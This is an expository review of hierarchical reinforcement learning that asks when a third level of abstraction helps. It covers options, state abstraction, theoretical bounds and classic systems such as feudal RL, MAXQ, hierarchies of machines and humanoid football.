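# Learning hierarchies with more than two levels of abstraction in reinforcement learning

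## What a level of abstraction is, and how levels are counted

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot's controller or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides the agent's decisions among several decision-makers. The upper ones make a few coarse choices, such as which room to walk to, and the lower ones fill in the detail, down to single motor commands. Most hierarchies trained so far have two levels. Researchers use the word "level" for several different things, so it helps to define it before asking whether a third level is worth having.

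### States, actions, rewards and values

At every time step the agent observes the *state* of its environment (for a robot, its position and the angles of its joints, say) and picks an *action*. The environment returns a number, the *reward*, and a new state. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing: for each state, it gives the probability of each action. Rewards arrive over time, and the usual way to add them up is with a *discount* factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less:

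$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives on the twentieth step contributes about 0.14 to this sum. The *value* of a state under a policy is the sum the agent can expect if it starts there and follows that policy. Values satisfy the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to the expected next reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state. Many learning methods adjust their value estimates to bring them closer to satisfying this equation. In the simplest methods, each update carries information back by a single step, so if the only reward lies at the end of a thousand-step task, the estimates near the start stay uninformative for a long time.

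All of this assumes that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A problem with this property is called a Markov decision process. *Primitive actions* are the smallest actions that the environment accepts, such as one motor command or one move on a grid. A *flat agent* has a single policy that chooses every primitive action.

### Options, and decisions that vary in length

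*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) introduced the *option*, the field's most common formal notion of a skill. An option has three parts: a set of states in which it may start, a policy it follows while running, and a stopping rule that gives, for each state, the probability of ending there. For example, an option for opening a door may start wherever there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the stopping rule ends it once the door is open. A primitive action is also an option, one that always ends after one step.

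An agent with options needs a further policy to choose among them. It picks an option, lets it run until it stops, then picks again. Seen from this upper policy, the world moves in jumps: a choice in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ some $k$ steps later, and $k$ depends on the option, the starting state and luck. A decision process whose steps vary in length like this is a *semi-Markov decision process*. Sutton and colleagues proved that any Markov decision process, together with any fixed set of options that run to completion, yields one. The proof is short. The starting state and the option between them settle the probabilities of where the option will end, after how many steps and with how much reward, so nothing that happened earlier matters to the upper policy. Standard learning rules then carry over with one change, shown here for Q-learning, which keeps an estimate $Q(s,o)$ of the value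 of starting option $o$ in state $s$:

$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma^{k} \max_{o'} Q(s',o') - Q(s,o)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the discounted reward collected while the option runs, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. If every option lasts one step, $k = 1$ and the rule is ordinary Q-learning. If an option lasts forty steps, one update carries information back across all forty.

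The standard form of this arrangement has two levels: a policy over options, and option policies that choose only primitive actions. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, adopt that restriction for simplicity and note that an option's policy could also choose other options. The theorem allows this because its proof covers options whose behaviour depends on everything that has happened since they started. An option built from other options behaves this way, since its next primitive action depends on which lower option is running. Options can therefore be built from other options to any depth.

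The theorem assumes that the lower options are fixed. If they are still learning, the same upper choice leads to different states at different times in training, an effect known as *non-stationarity*. Each level below the upper policy that is still learning adds another source of this change.

### Goals as the link between levels

The other main way to join levels is a *goal-conditioned policy*, which takes a goal as input alongside the state and can therefore pursue many goals with one set of parameters. Kaelbling's *Learning to Achieve Goals* (1993) gave an early algorithm for goals that change and reported that knowledge transferred well from one goal to another. In *Universal Value Function Approximators* (2015), Schaul, Horgan and colleagues trained a single value function $V(s,g)$ over states and goals, and it generalised to goals absent from its training. A goal-conditioned policy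 becomes part of a hierarchy when the policy above it outputs its goal, which is then called a *subgoal*.

Setting subgoals is formally a special case of using options, with one option for each goal, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. In practice, a designer who uses a small set of separate options has to decide how many to have and how to make them differ. An upper policy that sets subgoals can often choose any point in a continuous space, and the training signal for the level below is easy to obtain because it depends only on whether the agent reached the subgoal.

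### One ant, three ways

*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the Hierarchical Actor-Critic method with a simulated ant robot that has to cross several rooms to reach a goal. Each primitive action is a vector of joint torques. Suppose the crossing takes 1,000 primitive actions.

A flat agent has one policy, which takes the body's state and the final goal and outputs torques. Its *horizon*, the number of decisions a level must make to finish its task, is 1,000.

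With a second level added, the ant's upper policy chooses a position for the ant to reach, such as a spot near the next doorway. The lower policy then issues torques until the ant arrives or runs out of attempts. If the work is divided evenly between the levels, the upper policy sets about 32 subgoals, and the lower policy issues about 32 torque commands for each.

With three levels, the top policy sets a distant target position, the middle policy sets a nearer one on the way to it, and the bottom policy moves the joints. An even division then gives each level a horizon of ten. Levy and colleagues used similar horizons, allowing at most ten attempts per subgoal in their three-level robots and generally 20 to 30 in their two-level ones.

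The total number of decisions has gone up from 1,000 to 1,110, because the ant still needs every torque command and now needs 110 subgoals as well. But the longest chain of decisions that any one policy has to get right before it learns whether it succeeded is now shorter. If $n$ primitive actions are divided evenly among $d$ levels, each level's horizon is $n^{1/d}$, which for the ant is 1,000 with one level, about 32 with two, 10 with three and about 5.6 with four. The second level therefore cuts the horizon by a factor of about 32, the third by a factor of about three and the fourth by less than two. Real tasks don't divide evenly, so this is only a rough guide, but it gives some reason to expect a third level to help less than a second unless the task is very long.

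### How to count

From here on, a *level* is one decision-maker in the stack, either a trained policy or a planner that searches for good actions. The level that issues primitive actions is level 1, and *depth* is the number of levels. A flat agent has depth one, an agent with standard options has depth two, and the last version of the ant has depth three. Adding choices within a level doesn't increase depth, so eight options side by side make up one level, as does a goal-conditioned policy that can pursue a million goals. If an upper policy can also pick primitive actions directly, depth is the number of decision-makers in the longest chain from the task to the environment.

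Published counts often differ. Levy and colleagues get the same totals as this report but give their lowest policy the index 0. Riemer, Liu and Tesauro (2018), in *Learning Abstract Options*, also count one level for a flat agent and two for option-critic, a method that learns options and the policy over them together, but they number from the top, so their level 1 is the most abstract. Evans and Şimşek (2023), in *Creating Multi-Level Skill Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning*, count layers of skills above the primitive actions and leave out the agent's policy for choosing among the skills, so option-critic has a single level. Their figures are therefore one lower than this report's, and three layers of skills make a hierarchy of depth four.

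### Three meanings of "more levels"

Two systems with the same number of levels can differ in what their upper levels do. In *nested policies*, each policy directs the one below it, and the hierarchy may involve nothing more. Every level of the Hierarchical Actor-Critic ant receives the full state, including all the joint angles and velocities, even though the top level needs only information about rooms. Its levels differ in how long their decisions last. This is *temporal abstraction*, treating a stretch of many time steps as a single decision.

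In *nested descriptions of the state*, each higher level treats many detailed situations as one, which is called *state abstraction*. Dayan and Hinton, in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, divided a maze into quarters, each quarter into quarters again, and so on, and put a "manager" in charge of each square at each level. A manager receives the agent's location only to the precision at which it sets tasks. Designers can create such descriptions by hand, or a system can learn them. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, trained a stack of predictors on images of an ant in a maze and found that the upper levels kept the ant's position but lost much of the detail of its legs. Luo's lecture slides, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, cover both kinds of hierarchy by defining a higher level as one that ignores more detail, whether in actions or in states.

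*Planning at several timescales* uses a *world model*, a learned predictor of what happens after given actions, and needs no hierarchy of policies. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a system of depth two, in which one model predicts short steps and another predicts long jumps, both in the same description of the state. An upper planner searches for a sequence of long jumps that ends at the goal. The state predicted after the first jump becomes the target for a lower planner, which searches over primitive actions.

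A higher level can have both a longer timescale and a coarser description, and it then takes an experiment to tell which one improves performance. The upper levels of the H-JEPA system have both. Zhang and colleagues compared this system with a version whose levels all shared a single description, keeping the data and training settings the same. With three levels, separate descriptions nearly doubled the success rate on the ant maze, but they made little difference in two of the other three environments. A gain from adding a third level may therefore have little to do with that level's longer timescale.

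Coarse state descriptions also carry a risk that long decisions alone do not. Sutton and colleagues note that a plan made of options achieves the value the planner computed if the models of the options are correct, whereas planning over abstracted states generally has no such guarantee. For example, an ant lying on its back in a doorway has the same coarse position as an ant standing there, but the two have very different chances of reaching a goal. Dayan and Hinton acknowledge that what happens next can depend on details their upper-level managers cannot observe, and that this can make a problem insoluble.

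### What depth is supposed to buy

Hierarchy cannot raise the best achievable score, because a flat agent could in principle use primitive actions to produce any behaviour that options produce. An agent restricted to a poor set of options may do worse. The claims made for hierarchy are therefore about efficiency, and there are three, which the literature tends to conflate. Testing any of them for a third level requires a comparison with a good two-level agent, since beating a flat agent may only show that the second level was useful.

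One claim is that a hierarchy *speeds up learning of a single task*, because the agent explores in longer, more purposeful stretches and credit for a reward travels back over fewer decisions. Sutton and colleagues tested this on a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, with options that walk from anywhere in a room to one of its exits. Agents with these options reached the goal much sooner than ordinary Q-learning did, even in the first episode. But the agents started with the options, so the result leaves out the training needed to learn them. And when the goal was in the middle of a room, an agent with only the hallway options ended up worse than the others, because none of its options led there.

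*More efficient planning* means that an agent that already has a model of the world finds a good plan with less computation. On the same grid, with the goal in a hallway, planning with primitive actions spread correct values outward by one cell per sweep, while planning with hallway options spread them room by room and produced a complete optimal policy after two sweeps. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* reports the same kind of advantage with learned models, using up to three times less planning computation than a single-level planner. But extra options can also slow planning down, as in work cited by Sutton and colleagues where the initial value estimates were too optimistic.

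*Transfer* is the use of what an agent learned on some tasks to learn or solve different ones. Whether a hierarchy is worth learning may depend most on transfer, since Klissarov and colleagues warn that discovering a hierarchy can take more experience and computation than solving the problem with a flat agent. A hierarchy that needs more of both on its first task could still save them overall if it is reused on enough later tasks. A good learning curve on one task is therefore not evidence of transfer. Dayan and Hinton tested their agent on a second task by moving the goal after training. The agent was slow to stop searching the old location, but then explored efficiently because its lower levels had already learned how to get around. This was a mild test, since the walls had not moved and the lower levels' tasks had not changed.

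## What theory says a third level can gain and lose

The best case is an even division, like the one that gave each level of the ant ten decisions. If level $i$ in a stack of $k$ levels makes $h_i$ decisions for every decision of the level above it, the product $h_1 h_2 \cdots h_k$ must equal the length $T$ of the task. The longest horizon at any level is then smallest when all the $h_i$ are equal, at $T^{1/k}$.

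| Levels | Decisions per level, task of 1,000 steps | Decisions per level, task of 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 10 | 100 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 32 |

On the longer task a third level still cuts the horizon tenfold, against about threefold on the shorter one.

The even split assumes that every level can reach subgoals at the required distance. With two levels and 1,000 steps, the bottom level has to reach subgoals 32 steps away. If it can only learn to reach subgoals ten steps away, the upper level has to make 100 decisions, and adding a third level cuts the longest horizon from 100 decisions to 10. So a third level helps more when the bottom level can only reach nearby subgoals. The calculation also treats all decisions as equally hard, but choosing a good subgoal may be harder than choosing a good torque.

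Whether a third level helps also depends on the environment. With a discount factor $\gamma$, rewards matter over a horizon of roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which is 100 steps when $\gamma = 0.99$. *Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) studies abstract models that have their own discount factor and in which each state stands for a block of detailed states, such as a room. It proves a lower bound on the abstract discount factor for models that never underestimate what the agent can achieve. This bound implies that if the agent can leave some block after $k$ steps, the abstract discount factor is at least $\gamma^k$. When the quickest crossing takes ten steps, the horizon can shrink from 100 steps to about 10 abstract steps, but a single block that the agent can leave in one step keeps it at 100. Frequent rewards can also prevent the horizon from shrinking, as when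 the agent can collect the maximum reward at every step inside a block. By the same reasoning, a third level can shorten the horizon much further only if groups of rooms take much longer to cross than single rooms and rewards are rare even on that scale.

### Missed subgoals and second attempts

Suppose the ant has to reach 100 bottom-level subgoals in a row and reaches each with probability 0.95, independently of the others. It reaches all of them with probability $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006. Depth does not cause this loss, because the ant has to reach the same 100 subgoals whether a single upper policy picks them all or two upper levels share the work.

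If the ant can retry each missed subgoal once, the chance of reaching a given subgoal rises to $1 - 0.05^2 = 0.9975$, and the chance of reaching all 100 rises to 0.78. A hierarchy can provide this gain if one of its levels detects the miss and sets the subgoal again.

The benefit of retrying depends on which level retries. If a three-level ant has ten stretches of ten subgoals and only its top level retries, each stretch succeeds with probability 0.60 on one attempt and 0.84 on two, so all ten succeed with probability 0.17 even with two attempts each. Retrying single subgoals works much better because a failure then loses only one subgoal's work. If both upper levels may retry once, the ant finishes with probability 0.99, but so does a two-level ant that may retry each subgoal twice.

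Under these assumptions, a third level improves reliability little more than a few extra retries would. Its advantage has to come from failures that are not independent. If a door is locked, every further attempt at it fails too, and the ant needs a level that can choose another route. The ant may also be unable to retry, for example if it has landed on its back.

### Building long option models from short ones

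An agent that plans with options needs a model of each one: for every starting state, a prediction of the reward the option will collect and where it will end. Silver and Ciosek (2012), in *Compositional Planning Using Optimal Option Models*, showed how such models combine. They put the expected rewards in a vector $R$ and the outcomes in a matrix $P$. The entry of $P$ for states $s$ and $s'$ is the probability that the option ends in $s'$ when it starts in $s$, multiplied by $\gamma$ for each step it takes. The model of "run option 1, then option 2" is a matrix product:

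$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ R_1 & P_1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ R_2 & P_2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ R_1 + P_1R_2 & P_1P_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

For example, let $\gamma = 0.9$. Under option 1, the agent walks to the stairs in ten steps without reward, so the option's entry in $P_1$ is $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. Under option 2, the agent climbs the stairs in twenty steps and earns a reward of 1 on the last one, which is worth $0.9^{19} \approx 0.14$ at the foot of the stairs. The combined model gives $0.35 \times 0.14 \approx 0.05$, the correct value of a reward that arrives on the thirtieth step. The product has the same form as its factors, so it can be a factor in a longer model, to any depth.

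Silver and Ciosek built a planning algorithm on this. A person supplies a list of subgoals, and the algorithm keeps one option model for each. In every iteration it improves each model by choosing the best continuation from the primitive actions and all the current models, including the one it is improving. A model that jumps four steps ahead can therefore become one that jumps eight. Silver and Ciosek compared the algorithm with a flat planner and with a two-level planner that first built its options from primitive actions and then planned with them unchanged. One test was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, with a subgoal for each disc on each peg. The other was Nine Rooms, a grid of rooms nested inside larger rooms, with doorways as subgoals.

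| Problem | Flat: iterations (updates per state) | Two-level: iterations (updates per state) | Composed models: iterations (updates per state) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, 12 discs | 4,096 (4,096) | 1,142 (6,926) | 13 (272) |
| Tower of Hanoi, 8 discs, some moves random | 763 (10,059) | 335 (19,200) | 54 (6,858) |
| Nine Rooms, nested four deep | 214 (214) | 65 (595) | 24 (44) |

Each extra disc added one iteration for the composed models but doubled the number for the flat planner, so the difference is very large with twelve discs. But the composed models' iterations take more computation, because an update to an option model changes a whole row of the matrix, while the flat planner's update changes one number. When some moves were random, the flat planner also needed fewer updates per state on every puzzle with six discs or fewer.

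The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of depth either. The two-level planner not only had fewer levels than the compositional planner but also could not use one option to build another. Silver and Ciosek also note that their algorithm may need far fewer iterations than a flat planner even with a single subgoal, because it can combine a model with itself. Some of the gain may come from repeatedly doubling a model in this way, which needs no extra subgoals.

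These planners had exact models. Klissarov and colleagues point out that when models are learned, one that makes longer jumps covers the same horizon in fewer applications, so less error accumulates. This holds if the agent learns the long model accurately from its own data, but not if the long model is made by multiplying short ones, because their errors carry over.

### When hierarchy provably saves samples or computation

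Wen, Precup and colleagues (2020), in *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, asked what an environment must be like for hierarchy to help. They divide its states into regions, such as the rooms of a building, and count three things: $M$, the size of the largest region together with the states just outside its exits; $K$, the number of regions that really differ, since many rooms may have the same layout; and $|E|$, the total number of exit states. They then bound the learner's *regret*, the reward it loses over $T$ episodes compared with the best policy. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the bounds without and with this structure are

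$$H^{3/2}\,|S|\sqrt{|A|\,T} \qquad\text{and}\qquad H^{3/2}\,M\sqrt{K\,|A|\,T},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $H$ bounds the expected length of an episode. Take 100 rooms of 25 cells with two doors each, in five different layouts. Then $|S| = 2{,}500$ while $M\sqrt{K}$ is about 60, so the bound falls by a factor of about 40.

However, the learner in this theorem needs only one level. It saves samples by applying what it learns in one room to every room with the same layout, and it can then plan over the whole building with a flat planner. It also has to know from the start where the regions are and which ones match.

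The savings in computation come from a second level. Wen and colleagues solve each type of room several times, with different values attached to the exits each time, and then plan over the exits alone. If every option leads to a definite exit, one solution per exit is enough and the final plan is optimal. If exits are uncertain, the number of solutions needed for a good plan can grow exponentially with the number of exits per room.

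For the 100 rooms, with four actions and definite exits, their formulas give about 109,000 units of computation for two-level planning and 25 million for flat planning, ignoring constant factors. Choosing among the 200 exit states takes 80,000 of the 109,000. A third level that grouped rooms into floors could reduce only this part, so it would reduce the total by at most a factor of about four, compared with more than 200 for the second level. Wen and colleagues describe a building with both floors and rooms, but their theorems use one division at a time.

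An agent usually has to learn its upper and lower policies at the same time. *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case for two levels. When rewards are sparse, its bound on the number of training episodes is smaller than the bound for the matching flat algorithm by a factor equal to the number of high-level states. If the high-level states are 100 rooms, that factor is 100. Without sparse rewards, the hierarchical bound is smaller only if the number of high-level states exceeds the square of the subtask's horizon. These are upper bounds for two related algorithms, so they don't show that every flat learner must be slower.

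Jonsson and colleagues also ran both algorithms on grids of up to 324 small rooms. The hierarchical learner's episodes grew with the square root of the number of rooms, while the flat learner became too slow to run with 121 rooms. With only a few rooms, the hierarchical learner found a good policy sooner but took longer to certify that it was good.

All of these agents receive the division into subtasks in advance. In *Provable Hierarchy-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Chua, Lei and Lee (2023) proved that a learner can recover a hierarchy efficiently from earlier tasks if those tasks are diverse enough to reveal it.

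Yang and Maggioni (2026), in *Multi-level meta-reinforcement learning with skill-based curriculum*, proved a bound on planning iterations that holds for any number of levels. Their method turns whole policies at one level into single actions at the next. It solves the top level first, then uses each solution as the starting point for the level below. The total number of iterations is at most the sum of the iterations each level needs from its starting point. The theorem assumes that the best achievable values at neighbouring levels are close, and that little changes when a solution moves down a level. It covers planning with known models, and a teacher supplies the information about which skills belong together.

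How much this saves depends on how close the neighbouring levels are. At the standard worst-case rate, a planner with $\gamma = 0.99$ needs 917 iterations to reduce an error of 100 to 0.01. If the level above supplies a starting point with an error of 1, the planner still needs 459 iterations, and with an error of 0.02 it needs 69. Yang and Maggioni expect the lower levels to need few iterations, which requires either very good starting points or a problem easier than the worst case.

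### When the best parts make a worse whole

A hierarchy can also produce a poor solution even when each of its policies is the best possible for its own task. Suppose a robot has to leave a room and reach a charger. The hall door is three steps away, and the charger is ten steps beyond it. The garden door is five steps away, and the charger is two steps beyond it. A hatch would get the robot to the charger in five steps altogether, but none of the robot's subtasks uses it.

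If the subtask is to leave the room as quickly as possible, its best policy uses the hall door, and the whole trip takes 13 steps. This solution is *recursively optimal* because each policy is the best for its own subtask, given the policies below it. The *hierarchically optimal* solution is the best that the hierarchy allows, which here uses the garden door and takes 7 steps. A flat agent could use the hatch and arrive in 5 steps. Silver and Ciosek take both terms from Dietterich's work on MAXQ, a method for hand-designed hierarchies. They note that many hierarchical algorithms achieve only recursive optimality.

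The designer can fix the robot's subtask by giving each door a value that reflects the rest of the trip, much as Wen and colleagues assign values to exits. But then the subtask's solution depends on where the charger is, so the robot may have to learn it again when the charger moves. With three levels, the designer has to decide whether to use such values both for rooms and for floors. A policy for leaving the floor can be the best possible given its room policies and still lead to the wrong staircase for the trip as a whole.

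Even the recursively optimal solution may be ambiguous. Jonsson and colleagues give the example of a subtask with two end states, worth 1 and 0.99. A policy that reaches the second is nearly optimal for the subtask, but the level above may need the agent to reach the first. Their theorem therefore requires that a nearly optimal subtask policy also end in nearly the same states as an optimal one and collect nearly the same reward for the overall task. In all the examples they know of that meet this condition, the optimal policy for each subtask always ends in one particular state.

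### How losses add up across levels

The robot's hierarchy lost value through its choice of subtasks. An agent can lose more if its upper levels receive only a coarse description of the state. *Speeding Up Planning in Markov Decision Processes via Automatically Constructed Abstractions* (2012) bounds the loss with separate terms for these two sources, restricting actions and merging states.

Cipollone and colleagues illustrate the first source with a room that has two entrances. The far exit is 11 steps from one entrance and 21 from the other. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward just beyond the exit is worth about 0.57 from the nearer entrance and 0.34 from the farther one. An upper level whose state records only that the agent is in this room has to use one value for both. Their method lets the upper level's values also depend on which room the agent came from, which helps when the entrances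 lead from different rooms, but not when both lead from the same one.

Small mismatches of this kind can add up to a large loss of reward over a long task. In Cipollone and colleagues' bound, an error in the predicted reward of a block can reduce the reward over the whole task by up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the size of the error, which is 100 times for $\gamma = 0.99$.

*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) gives a simpler bound. If the agent always has an option within $\varepsilon$ of the best choice, it can lose at most $\varepsilon$ now, $\gamma\varepsilon$ at the next step and so on, which adds up to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the total loss is at most 1, compared with a highest possible value of 100 if rewards never exceed 1. Abel also proved a converse. If the whole hierarchy loses at most some amount, then every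 state must have at least one available option within that amount of the best.

Abel then stacked such abstractions and found that the bound on lost value grows linearly with the number of layers, as long as the values at neighbouring layers are consistent. A three-level agent has two layers of abstraction, so if each can reduce value by up to 1, the two together can reduce it by up to about 2. This penalty is mild, but the bound applies to the best policy the hierarchy can express, which a learner may not find.

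Yang and Maggioni's method can avoid a lasting loss because its final pass plans with primitive actions and can correct whatever the upper levels got wrong. They tested this by leaving useful actions out of the third level of a maze task with keys and doors. This gave the lower levels a poor starting solution, but the method still reached the best policy and beat a flat planner. However, the final pass has to work through the full, detailed problem.

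## Deep hierarchies designed by people

Most of the results above assume that someone has already divided the task into parts. Designers have built working hierarchies on that basis since the early 1990s, some with three or more levels. These systems differ a good deal in what the designers supplied and what they left to learning, which affects how much the results can show about depth.

### Feudal reinforcement learning

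Dayan and Hinton gave every region of their nested maze a manager, which issues orders to the manager of whichever smaller region the agent is in. An order is either to move north, south, east or west into the neighbouring region, or to search for the goal inside the current one. If the manager of the whole maze orders a move south out of the north-west quarter, the manager of that quarter picks a move between smaller blocks that should help the agent get there, and so on down to the lowest manager, which picks a step to a neighbouring square. An 8-by-8 maze needs three levels of managers, and a 32-by-32 maze divided in the same way needs five.

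Managers follow two rules. Under *reward hiding*, a manager rewards the one below for carrying out its order, whether or not the order was good. If the top manager sends the agent to the wrong quarter, the managers below are still rewarded for getting it there, so they can learn to move around well before the agent has found the goal. Under *information hiding*, a manager receives only the agent's coarse position and the order from directly above. It has no access to orders from higher up or to the steps the lower levels took, which keeps its table of values small.

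A manager also updates its value for an order only if the levels below carried out the order. This keeps the failures of half-trained subordinates out of its estimates, but it means the lower levels have to learn first. Dayan and Hinton observed this pattern and found that the upper levels later learned useful orders of their own, helped by having few states to consider.

In a 32-by-32 maze, the feudal agent was at first slower than flat Q-learning, because it wasted many steps on impossible orders and searching in the wrong places. It then learned much faster, since a single high-level order could send it to a distant part of the maze. In more complex mazes, it overtook the flat agent after fewer rounds of training. Dayan and Hinton did little to tune the learning parameters, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. They also didn't compare different numbers of levels on the same maze,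 so a two-level agent might have done as well.

The designers supplied the regions, the possible orders and the rules for rewarding them, and the agent learned all of its managers' choices. One drawback is that every manager has to learn to carry out every order it might receive, including orders that are never useful.

### MAXQ and the taxi

A feudal manager chooses commands using only the values learned at its own level, without the lower levels' estimates of the reward they will receive from the environment while carrying out a command. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) presents a method that passes those estimates up the hierarchy, and reports that it outperformed feudal Q-learning on the feudal maze task.

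Dietterich's main example is a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid with four marked locations. A passenger waits at one of them and wants to go to one of them. The taxi has six primitive actions: four moves, Pickup and Putdown. Each action costs 1, an illegal Pickup or Putdown costs 10, and a delivery earns 20. There are 500 states, from 25 taxi positions, five places the passenger can be (including inside the taxi) and four destinations. The programmer divides the task into subtasks and states which ones each may call:

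| Subtask | Goal | May call |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Complete the whole trip | Get, Put |
| Get | Passenger is in the taxi | Navigate, Pickup |
| Put | Passenger is at the destination | Navigate, Putdown |
| Navigate | Taxi is at a given location | North, South, East, West |

The longest chain runs from Root through Get or Put to Navigate, so the hierarchy has three levels. Because Get and Put both call Navigate, the agent has to learn only once how to drive to each location.

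If subtask $i$ calls action $a$ in state $s$, the value of that choice splits into two parts:

$$Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a)$$

Here $V(a,s)$ is the reward the agent can expect while carrying out $a$, and the *completion term* $C(i,s,a)$ is the reward it can expect afterwards, while finishing $i$. If $a$ is itself a subtask, $V(a,s)$ splits in the same way, and so on down to a primitive action.

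Suppose the taxi is one square south of the passenger, and the destination is seven moves from the passenger's location. The trip takes one move, a Pickup, seven more moves and a Putdown. That costs 10 and earns 20, so the state is worth 10. MAXQ assembles this number from four stored values:

$$\underbrace{-1}_{\text{move north}} + \underbrace{0}_{\text{finish Navigate}} + \underbrace{(-1)}_{\text{finish Get}} + \underbrace{12}_{\text{finish Root}} = 10$$

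The 12 is the delivery reward of 20 minus one for each of the eight actions that remain after Get. Root doesn't have to store the penalty for reaching the passenger, because it obtains this from Get, which obtains most of it from Navigate.

The split alone doesn't save memory. If every subtask stores values for all 500 states, MAXQ needs 14,000 numbers, compared with 3,000 for flat Q-learning. The saving comes from state abstraction, because each subtask can ignore whatever has no effect on it:

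| Values stored for | Full state | With state abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards of primitive actions | 3,000 | 8 |
| Navigate | 8,000 | 400 |
| Get and Put | 2,000 | 208 |
| Root | 1,000 | 16 |
| Total | 14,000 | 632 |

Navigate can ignore the passenger, which leaves 25 positions, four targets and four moves. Root's saving comes from Get always ending with the taxi at the passenger's location, wherever the taxi started. The value of finishing the trip therefore depends only on the 16 combinations of pickup point and destination. This holds only without discounting, because a discount factor makes the value also depend on how long Get took, and therefore on where the taxi started.

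In *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Dietterich gave five conditions under which a subtask can safely ignore part of the state, and proved that the agent still converges to a recursively optimal policy, a guarantee that feudal Q-learning lacks.

Dietterich tested MAXQ on a harder version of the task, in which moves sometimes slip sideways and the passenger sometimes changes destination just after the ride begins. With state abstraction, MAXQ reached the best performance its hierarchy allows after about 40,000 steps, and flat Q-learning took roughly twice as long. Without state abstraction, MAXQ started better than flat Q-learning but took longer to converge. Both versions of MAXQ had the same three levels, so longer decisions alone were not enough to beat the flat agent. Dietterich didn't test a two-level version, such as a Root that calls Navigate, Pickup and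 Putdown directly, so the contribution of Get and Put is unknown.

Given more time, the flat agent did better than the strict hierarchy. The strict hierarchy finishes each subtask before reconsidering, so it responds late when the passenger changes destination. Dietterich therefore gradually let the agent reconsider after every primitive action, using the values stored at all levels, and MAXQ then also reached optimal performance. The agent learned every policy and value in these experiments, but the programmer wrote the task graph, the goals and the state abstractions, and could easily make mistakes. For example, Dietterich describes a natural-looking goal for a two-room maze that would make the agent walk back and forth between the rooms forever.

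### Hierarchies of abstract machines

A programmer may know more about a task than what its subgoals are. In *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, Parr and Russell let the programmer write part of the policy as a set of small programs called machines. A machine can take an action, call another machine, stop and return control, or reach a choice point, where the programmer has left several options open. The agent learns only what to do at the choice points. Parr and Russell proved that it converges to the best policy the machines allow, which is a stronger guarantee than MAXQ's recursive optimality. Dietterich points out a drawback of the stronger guarantee. The agent has to consider what comes after a subtask when learning how to do it, so it can ignore less of the state.

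Parr and Russell tested the method in a maze of about 3,600 states, with hallways full of obstacles. Their hierarchy has three levels. The top machine chooses a direction at each intersection. A middle machine takes the agent along the hallway and, at an obstacle, chooses whether to back away or follow the wall, and on which side. The bottom machines carry out these manoeuvres and, according to Dietterich's description, contain no choice points. The agent therefore learned which choices to make in the upper two levels, while the lowest level was written entirely by people.

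The agent needed 270,000 iterations to reach the performance that flat Q-learning reached in 9,000,000. Parr and Russell attribute the speed-up to the knowledge they put into the machines.

Dietterich rebuilt most of this hierarchy in MAXQ, with subtasks nested five deep. Subtasks can ignore almost none of the state in this task, and MAXQ had to store 52,043 values, compared with fewer than 16,704 for flat Q-learning. MAXQ still converged about ten times faster. Smaller tables could explain the gain in the taxi task, but not here. The gain more likely came from the subtasks ruling out most of the useless behaviour in advance. A flat or two-level agent might benefit from many of the same restrictions, but neither Dietterich nor Parr and Russell tested this.

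### Humanoid football in three stages

These agents moved around grids, where a designer can list the subtasks and a table can hold every value. In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021) trained teams of two simulated players in three stages. Each player has 56 controllable joints and chooses a target position for each joint every 30 milliseconds.

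The first stage taught the players to move. Liu and colleagues took about 1 hour and 45 minutes of motion capture from human footballers and cut it into clips of four to eight seconds. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate policy to imitate each clip, then trained a single network to imitate all these policies. This *motor module* takes the body's state and a list of 60 numbers, the "motor intention", and outputs joint targets. The researchers then froze the module. Random motor intentions tend to produce coordinated, human-like movement, so exploring with them is much more productive than choosing joint targets at random.

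In the second stage, players practised four drills: following a moving target, dribbling towards one, shooting, and kicking the ball to a distant point. For each drill, Liu and colleagues selected the best player and trained a second policy, a *drill prior*, to imitate it without seeing the drill's target. The dribbling prior, for example, favours dribbling but no particular direction. They froze these priors too.

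The third stage was two-against-two football, played within a population of 16 learning agents for 80 billion steps, or about six weeks. Players received rewards for goals, for moving towards the ball and for sending the ball towards the opponents' goal. Training also penalised them for deviating too far from a mixture of the four drill priors.

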